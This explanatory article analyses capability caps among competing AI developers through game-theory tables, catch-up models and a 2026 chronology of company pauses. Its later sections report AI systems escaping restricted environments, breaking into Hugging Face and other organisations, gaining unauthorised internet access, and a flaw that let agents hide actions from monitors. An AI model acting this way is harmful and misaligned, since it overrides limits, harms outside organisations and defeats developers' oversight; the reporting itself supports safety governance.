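# Unilateral, conditional and collective capability caps among competing AI developers

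## What a capability cap is and why rivals matter

A capability cap is a limit on how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system a developer will train, use internally or release. A cap could be set at any level, but the usual reason for having one is that developers should not build systems they cannot show to be safe. This puts the cap at the highest level of capability that current methods can show to be safe. That level, the safety threshold, rises as the methods improve. A developer well below the threshold can train at full speed, but one that has reached it has to wait for safety research to raise it.

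In this debate, "racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means developing no faster than safety work can follow. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "pacing" in much this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training. Instead, companies take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm the result.

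The word "demonstrate" in the definition is vague. Under the checkpoints that Amodei favours, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a developer whose model reaches a defined capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Nobody has settled how much evidence would be enough or what the capability levels should be. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's later proposal for a law gives no values and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

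A developer can apply a cap at any of three stages, the earliest of which is training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that pretraining, in which a large language model acquires its basic abilities from a dataset, is the longest and most expensive part of building the model. Only a cap at this stage prevents the system from existing, so no one can steal it and it cannot escape control. It also delays every later stage.

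The next stage is internal use, where a model can do damage without ever leaving the company. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Such a model can also help its makers build the next one, so a company could release nothing and still pull ahead. In a small experiment aimed at this stage, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

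Releasing a model adds the danger of misuse by outsiders, and release is the stage the public sees. A cap on release alone still allows training and internal use, which rivals can observe far less easily than a product launch.

### Unilateral, conditional and collective caps

A unilateral cap is one that a developer keeps whatever its rivals do. The closest recent example is Anthropic's decision, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that Anthropic had decided the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. The decision did not depend on what other companies did. It is a weak example, though, because smaller internal research continued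 during the delay and Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A conditional cap is one that a developer keeps only while stated facts about its rivals hold. Anthropic's safety policy used to contain one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The company promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. But a footnote in the policy's second version said that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers thought the promise was unconditional, and some of them lost trust in the company when they learned otherwise.

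A collective cap binds several developers or states at once, by agreement or by law. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for one, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. The letter set its limit at an existing model rather than at a demonstrated level of safety, but it still proposed a collective cap, since the same limit would have applied to every developer. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He now argues that a year or two of extra time would be very valuable.

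Rivals matter because the danger and the profit both depend on what every developer does. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that slows down alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition pushes each company and each country not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier development. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, adds that a company may not know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

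### The game in a two-by-two table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents this worry as a small table. Two developers each decide whether to keep to a cap or race. The first number in each cell is one developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
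|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds, the developer gets 3 by holding and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by holding and 2 by racing. A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. Racing is therefore the developer's best response whether the rival holds or races. The rival faces the same numbers, so both race and each ends up with 2.

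That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could move from 3 to 4 by breaking away, so neither can secure it by its own decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would rather have the 3 from joint restraint than the 2 from joint racing.

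So far the table has no disaster in it. Suppose that whenever anyone races there is some chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally, whoever caused it. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 15 comes to 1.5. Subtract 1.5 from every outcome in which at least one side races:

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
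| **Developer races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A developer now does better by holding if its rival holds (3 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if its rival races (0.5 against −0.5). The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

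The switch from one game to the other comes when the expected loss, L, exceeds 1. Against a restrained rival, racing yields 4 − L and holding yields 3, so holding is better once L exceeds 1, the bonus a lone racer gets in the first table. Against a racing rival, racing yields 2 − L and holding yields 1 − L, so L doesn't affect the choice. A developer that is certain its rival will race therefore does better by racing too, however terrible the disaster, provided that its own racing adds nothing to the danger.

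In an assurance game, a developer's best choice therefore depends largely on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If it puts that probability at p, holding does better on average than racing when p × L is greater than 1. With a loss L of 1.5, it has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint, and with a loss of 3, more than one-third sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust can't make holding the better choice, because a developer gains by racing even when it is completely sure its rival will hold back.

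So a cap that works in one game may fail in the other. In the assurance game, a unilateral cap that rivals can see and believe is enough to make them hold too, because holding is their best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, their best response is still to race. A conditional cap protects a developer from the worst outcome, holding alone, if the developer notices in time that its rival has started racing. A collective cap with a penalty greater than 1 for racing makes holding the best response in either game, but someone must be able to detect racing and enforce the penalty.

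### Which table describes AI

Much of the dispute over caps is about which of these tables fits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues for the gloomier one, concluding that acceleration by everyone is the only Nash equilibrium in AI development, although everyone would be better off with coordinated restraint. Part of its reasoning is that falling behind looks like a certain and immediate loss, while a catastrophe looks possible and distant, so fear of falling behind leads even a cautious actor to risk catastrophe.

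*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because its cost falls on every player alike, enters every payoff identically and cancels out. The tables above show that this holds in the right-hand column, where the rival races, but not in the left-hand column, where the developer's own restraint prevents the disaster. The conclusion therefore depends on somebody going ahead whatever the developer does. People who believe their rivals will do so will find it convincing, but a cap is supposed to change that belief.

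*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the argument for racing depends on the prisoner's dilemma table but disputes the payoffs in it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The paper argues that racing raises several kinds of risk, that its prize may be smaller than racers suppose, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The table is too simple to capture the last objection, because it assumes that both sides choose once and at the same time.

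Both sides may also prefer a race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 in a single round for playing unsafely against a safe opponent, 2 if both play unsafely, 1 if both play safely and 0.6 for playing safely against an unsafe opponent. Each player earns more when both play unsafely than when both play safely, so a single round poses no dilemma; this ordering is called deadlock. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk that the player bears privately. With the paper's numbers, joint safety gives the higher total payoff once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent.

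How dangers combine matters as much as how large they are. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer considers two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. He sets the benefit of starting at 1 and the expected damage to each party at r, again as assumptions. If the damage adds up when both start, at r = 1/4 both are glad that both started, at r = 3/4 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 3/2 neither should start whatever the other does. If the damage does not add up, because the process either ends in catastrophe for everyone or never does, r = 3/2 instead gives a stag hunt.

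In the example above, the same change would mean that a second racer doubles the expected loss of 1.5. Joint racing would then have a payoff of 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the −0.5 from holding alone, so restraint would be the best response in both columns. A developer that justifies racing by saying its rivals will race anyway therefore also has to show that its own racing adds little to the danger from theirs. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two extremes.

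Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle in either flat burns everything down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles regardless may as well enjoy some too. Neither would light one if he lived there alone. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles. His best explanation is that they did so out of habit when candles were tiny, and kept doing so when only large ones were on sale.

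Which payoff table fits may also change with circumstances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) maps two states' choices by the size of the catastrophic risk and the capability gap between them, and identifies four strategic situations. In one, a "trust game", both prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing while the other races on. In another, "preemption", both fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A capability cap could fall under either, since it limits a capability race and is itself a safe practice.

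### A short chronology

- 2018: In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, a promise missing from its newer principles, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems above GPT-4.
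- September 2023: Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety policy tying required safeguards to capability levels, and 11 others have since adopted similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count.
- February 2026: Anthropic put a rewritten policy into force, dropping its pledge to pause and recasting its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.
- September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace, and the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed one within nine hours of a single Saturday, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported.
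- November 2026: Amodei asked for a law to pace the frontier and announced Anthropic's training delay, and hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may outstrip people.

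## When one developer caps itself alone

The usual objection to a unilateral cap is that it gives up the developer's lead without making anyone safer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, describes the risk that a company that pauses alone throws away years of effort and falls behind its competitors for no gain in safety. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic applies the same worry to countries, arguing that democracies must keep their lead over authoritarian states.

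The objection to capping alone rests on four claims. The first is that rivals would keep building after the capped developer stopped, and the second is that they would be less careful. The third is that the capped developer, once behind, would lose its influence and its ability to study the strongest systems. The fourth is that rivals would catch up quickly, which matters because a developer that could pause for a year and still lead would lose little by doing so.

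### Whether rivals continue, and how carefully

If one developer capped itself, its rivals would very probably continue. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries Bloomberg Businessweek reporting, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to go along. Investors also push developers to continue. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. By committing money on that scale, Anthropic is betting on speed as much as its competitors are.

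Rivals could keep building after one developer caps itself without racing at full speed whatever anyone else does. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, government and other sectors, and that AGI is not their goal. *Against racing to AGI* cites research that reached a similar view based on China's public rhetoric and investment. A rival of this kind keeps building, but its speed depends on its chips, its money and what it can copy from the leader.

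The claim that rivals are less careful has less support. Anthropic warns in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened, and it does not compare its precautions with anyone else's. OpenAI was unsure of its rivals' standards when it paused in September.

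There is better evidence for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The developer then can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. *Open-weight models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If a developer's cap lets open-weight rivals take the lead, anyone can therefore download the most capable models. It is much harder to say which of the big American companies are careless, since three of them publicly supported a slowdown after the same run of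 incidents.

### What a developer loses by falling behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, but first give two reasons for safety researchers to want the strongest systems: findings about weak systems may not hold for stronger ones, and strong systems can do some of the safety research themselves. But a developer that stops training still has the best model it has built. It loses access to the strongest systems only when somebody else builds a stronger one and keeps it private, so this loss depends on how quickly competitors catch up.

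Influence is harder to assess. Anthropic says in its policy that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to advance the public benefit, but it treats this as obvious. Some of that influence comes from revenue, which a capability lead protects less than one might expect. Bloomberg Businessweek, in a report carried by El Financiero, had seven models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop. Most got everything working. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers were already leaving for cheaper models while Anthropic was ahead. One start-up, Polsia, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, though its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

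If all American laboratories slowed together, they would lose revenue, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. An American company that slowed alone would be at greater risk of losing business to competitors, because its customers could switch to another American company's model that is nearly as good.

### How large the leads are

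According to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours puts the current gap at about six and a half months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware on 27 November 2026, reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American developers have made it harder to train weaker models on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

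Other measures make the race look closer. MeriTalk, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that American and Chinese models had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and that the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* finds open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Epoch AI measured an average open-weight lag of four months between January and May 2026, and in October found a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills.

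These are leads over Chinese developers, the followers that people worry about most, but an American developer that capped itself alone would first lose its place to its American competitors, which are closer behind. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta all between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Index points don't convert neatly into months, and the index leaves out models that laboratories keep for their own use. Even so, a company estimating how long it could stand still should start from its closest competitor's lag, which is shorter than any of the Chinese figures.

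Amodei argues that the United States can slow down by itself only by as much as its lead over China, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if it slows by more. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them seemed to have a clear answer, and she suspects that the working answer is always "larger". Amodei's rule also assumes that a six-month lead allows six months of standing still, but it may allow more.

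### How long a follower needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a leading country and a following one. The follower has two sources of progress. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to those behind it, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower gains a + δG in capability each month.

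When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. Starting from a gap of G₀, it follows the curve

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

and it reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Gan writes u for δG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. While the leader keeps moving and the follower keeps pace, both advance by 13.3 + 3.4 = 16.7 points a month, so the follower is 100 ÷ 16.7 = 6 months behind. If the leader then stops, u is 13.3 ÷ 3.4, or about 3.9, and the follower catches up in ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133 = 1.59 ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. It covers the first half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the second half. By the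 end there is almost nothing left to copy, and the follower advances at little more than its own 3.4 points a month.

Gan did not discover the twelve months, however. He took both the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked back to the amount of diffusion that would make them fit together. In this simple version diffusion has to supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. What the mathematics does establish is that a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead whenever there is any diffusion at all. How much longer depends on how much the follower copies. Gan also has a fuller version, in which compute grows and better models speed up research, and it gives these times for a follower six months behind:

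| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Months to catch a leader that has halted |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 |

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American ones, which suggests that copying matters a lot. But 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, a smaller advantage than in the top row of Gan's table. The follower in that row does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, whereas a sixteenth is about 6 per cent. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute would work at a quarter of the leader's pace, close to the 27 per cent in his second row. On his assumptions,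 China's catch-up time looks closer to nine months than to twelve, if one treats each country's compute as a single pool.

The cushion may vanish when the rivals are companies in the same country. In Gan's model, a follower that has the same compute as the leader, starts six months behind and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months. American laboratories copy one another, but they also have large research programmes of their own, which don't slow down as the gap closes.

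### Slowing without stopping

A capped developer may still make progress. Suppose the leader keeps moving at a steady speed ν. The gap G then changes by ν − a − δG each month and settles at (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research, the follower never passes the leader. Otherwise it eventually does, unless the leader reaches the finish first.

In the example with round numbers, the leader advances 16.7 points a month and the follower's own research adds 3.4. The leader could therefore drop to about a fifth of its speed and stay in front, but with a smaller safety margin. At half speed, the gap shrinks from 100 points towards 37, and the time the leader could stop before the follower catches up falls from twelve months to a little under seven.

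In the fuller version of Gan's model, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely if it devotes about 0.86 per cent of its compute to capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. With 0.5 per cent, it loses the lead after about 20 months. A leader right at the 0.86 per cent threshold stays ahead but has no time to react to anything.

### What a lone pause does to the danger

Staying ahead during a pause helps only if the pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan gives each country a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The hazard comes partly from using a capable AI system and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research lowers both, and what a country learns early also makes its later systems safer. The danger lasts through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning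 engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe in this period is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps up its safety research, the chance is 29 per cent. The table gives these chances, in per cent, alongside those for other ways of slowing down. The follower races throughout in every case.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Part starting with the leader | Part starting with the follower | Chance if the danger lasts until both countries finish |
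|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Pauses 12 months, continues safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Pauses 12 months, gives all compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Holds capability research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Slows to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Lets researchers use only models from some months earlier | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |

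The first two rows go against the ceding argument. Gan's follower is less careful by assumption, since it builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, but most of the danger in a race still comes from the leader, which reaches the most dangerous levels first. A careful developer can therefore reduce the total danger by stopping, even when its rival is less careful, provided it uses the time for safety research. If it spends the year only serving customers, it loses the lead and the chance of catastrophe is still 71 per cent.

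The two bottom rows support the argument. A risk ceiling and a rule against using the latest models in research cut the chance that the leader's own development causes a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. But when a follower is racing, both raise the total risk above the 80 per cent of an open race. They slow the leader late, when its systems are already very capable and the danger per month is high. The follower catches up, so two dangerous programmes run for longer. This is a problem for capability caps, because a cap that binds only when a developer reaches the limit of what it can show to be safe also tends to bind late. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start of the takeoff period does far better.

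Gan's results depend heavily on his inputs. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance that an unpaced leader ends in catastrophe come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the numbers a scenario. With a 36-month takeoff, the risk of catastrophe is 87 per cent with racing and 49 per cent with the best lone pause. The largest assumption is that all danger ends as soon as one country finishes, as though the winner then protected everybody. Without that assumption, as the last column shows, the benefit of a lone pause shrinks to five percentage points. Gan's follower also never reacts to the leader, so the claim that rivals continue is an assumption of the model.

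The leader and follower here are also countries. When one company pauses, the other companies in its country don't, and a foreign follower can keep learning from them. Gan's 29 per cent applies to a national government that can hold back its whole industry, which a single laboratory cannot do.

### Time for safety work, less to copy, and example

One reply to the ceding argument is that racing uses up the time in which anyone could make the technology safe. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, borrows a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which safety research raises the safety threshold (the paper's "safety range") and ordinary AI research raises the capability level a developer has reached. The developer runs tests to see how close the two are, and it has to be able to stop if it is about to cross the threshold. A developer that can't stop gains little from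 knowing that its next system will be unsafe, so racing makes much of the safety research that is supposed to make the race survivable less useful.

They also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI systems is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. If a generation lasts twelve months at the slower pace and six in a race, then after four generations the racers have had 24 months of safety research and the others 48. The shortfall exists at every level of capability and grows as the levels become more dangerous.

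People who favour racing reply that a month of research with a strong model is worth more than a month with a weak one. The disagreement probably depends on this point. Gan's calibration supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because in it a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. If the yield rose steeply with capability, an early pause would achieve much less. The argument for pausing early is also stronger for the world as a whole than for one developer. A lone cap gives its owner more time with its own systems, but rivals still reach the next level on their own schedule and gain from the extra research only if they adopt it. In Gan's harsher case, where danger lasts until both countries finish, the leader's pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety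 progress.

Another reply is that a leader that stops also stops giving its followers new work to learn from. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they distil American models, reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and read about promising techniques. If that is worth six months of progress, and American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. The reply is strong when a whole country slows but weaker when only one company does, because followers can learn from another leader instead.

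A visible cap may also set an example. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, so developers imitate each other's public commitments, although publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an actor that races persuades its opponents that they must race too, and may wrongly convince them that joint restraint is impossible. An actor that holds back can still influence them in other ways, including negotiation and deterrence.

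They revise the prisoner's dilemma table accordingly. They start from the earlier payoffs, except that a developer holding back alone gets 0. The extra dangers of a race lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about whether a lead would bring lasting dominance lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Holding back now has the same payoff as racing if the rival is restrained, but a lower one if the rival races, 0 against 1. The two philosophers decline to say what an actor should do if it is certain that its opponent will race, because they think nobody is in that position. They also wrote that no race to AGI was yet under way, pointing to low government investment and to the number of leading models that anyone could download. A year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described competition that was already pressing companies not to slow down.

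### "Others will do it anyway"

The ceding argument often rests on a simpler one, that a developer's own contribution to the danger is small because others will build the same systems whatever it does. This reasoning can be accurate. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races. If all five race, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 41 per cent. If one drops out, it is 34 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that its racing adds only seven percentage points, and each can decide that staying in front is worth the added risk. All five then race, and the chance of catastrophe is 41 per cent, when it would have been zero if none of them had raced.

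The excuse that one developer adds little risk also gets stronger as the technology gets more dangerous. If each racer has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one is 97 per cent with five racers and 94 per cent with four, so each adds only about three points. Where the damage isn't cumulative, as in one of Conitzer's cases, a fifth racer adds nothing, and each of the five can call its own share zero.

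Private incentives make things worse, because a company that counts only its own losses ignores most of even those seven points. Gan applies his takeoff model to companies in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), and calculates that takeoff would last 18 months if three laboratories competed and 69 months if they all followed a common rule. The gap comes partly from the risk each laboratory imposes on the others and partly from the contest for the commercial prize. These figures too come from a calibration to assumed values. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu describe a similar temptation in ordinary business use of AI, where a firm that deploys systems nobody has checked keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else.

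None of this changes the seven points for a developer that can't affect what the others do, which may be the position of a small company whose methods nobody copies and whose conduct nobody watches. A frontier developer does affect the others, because followers learn from its models and rivals treat its speed as a reason for their own. The calculation holds their behaviour fixed, so it leaves out whatever the developer adds to their pace. A developer that argues others will go ahead anyway should also expect its rivals to argue the same, and if they do, some of those others are going ahead because of the developer itself.

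## What happened when companies slowed down in 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own work without waiting for rivals to do the same. These episodes are the closest thing to a test of the ceding argument, but they are a weak test because most lasted only days or weeks and almost everything known about them comes from the companies themselves.

In the earliest case, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is scornful of Anthropic. An unauthorised group also got access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it and called it too dangerous for the public.

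### The summer halts

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time.

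On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. On 18 August, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.) OpenAI used the time to attack and repair its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared.

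Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI did not make the pause conditional on what rivals did, and outsiders had little means of checking it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

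One of the August measures resembled a capability cap, in that a model's capability triggered it and meeting a security standard lifted it. Because Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI required its strictest security for every job that involved the model, and many of those jobs did not resume until their computing environments met the new standard. But the measure limited only the conditions in which OpenAI could run Astra, not how capable the next model could be.

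Anthropic had a similar incident. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. It said it had suspended some evaluations and some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company went on releasing models in the following months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines.

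### OpenAI's September pause and a shelved release

OpenAI's next pause was shorter but covered more. In September, an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a mistake for the 20th.

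During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, including the widely used web data-compression tool Brotli, and errors in how OpenAI had set up its services. They used these to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched what it found and restarted training without internet access. It also reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The repairs were useful because they made escape harder, but they did not make the models less inclined to try.

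OpenAI alone judged that it was safe to end the pause, and it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The day before, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

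On 28 September, while the pause was still in effect, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. None of the reasons it gave involved rivals. Outsiders can see a shelved release more easily than any other kind of restraint, since the product does not appear, but they can't see whether the company's own staff still use the model.

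### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced a six-week delay at Anthropic on 30 November. La Nación reports that he wrote that the company was not responding to a security incident or to a credible fear that one had occurred. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief could copy, and to improve the model's alignment.

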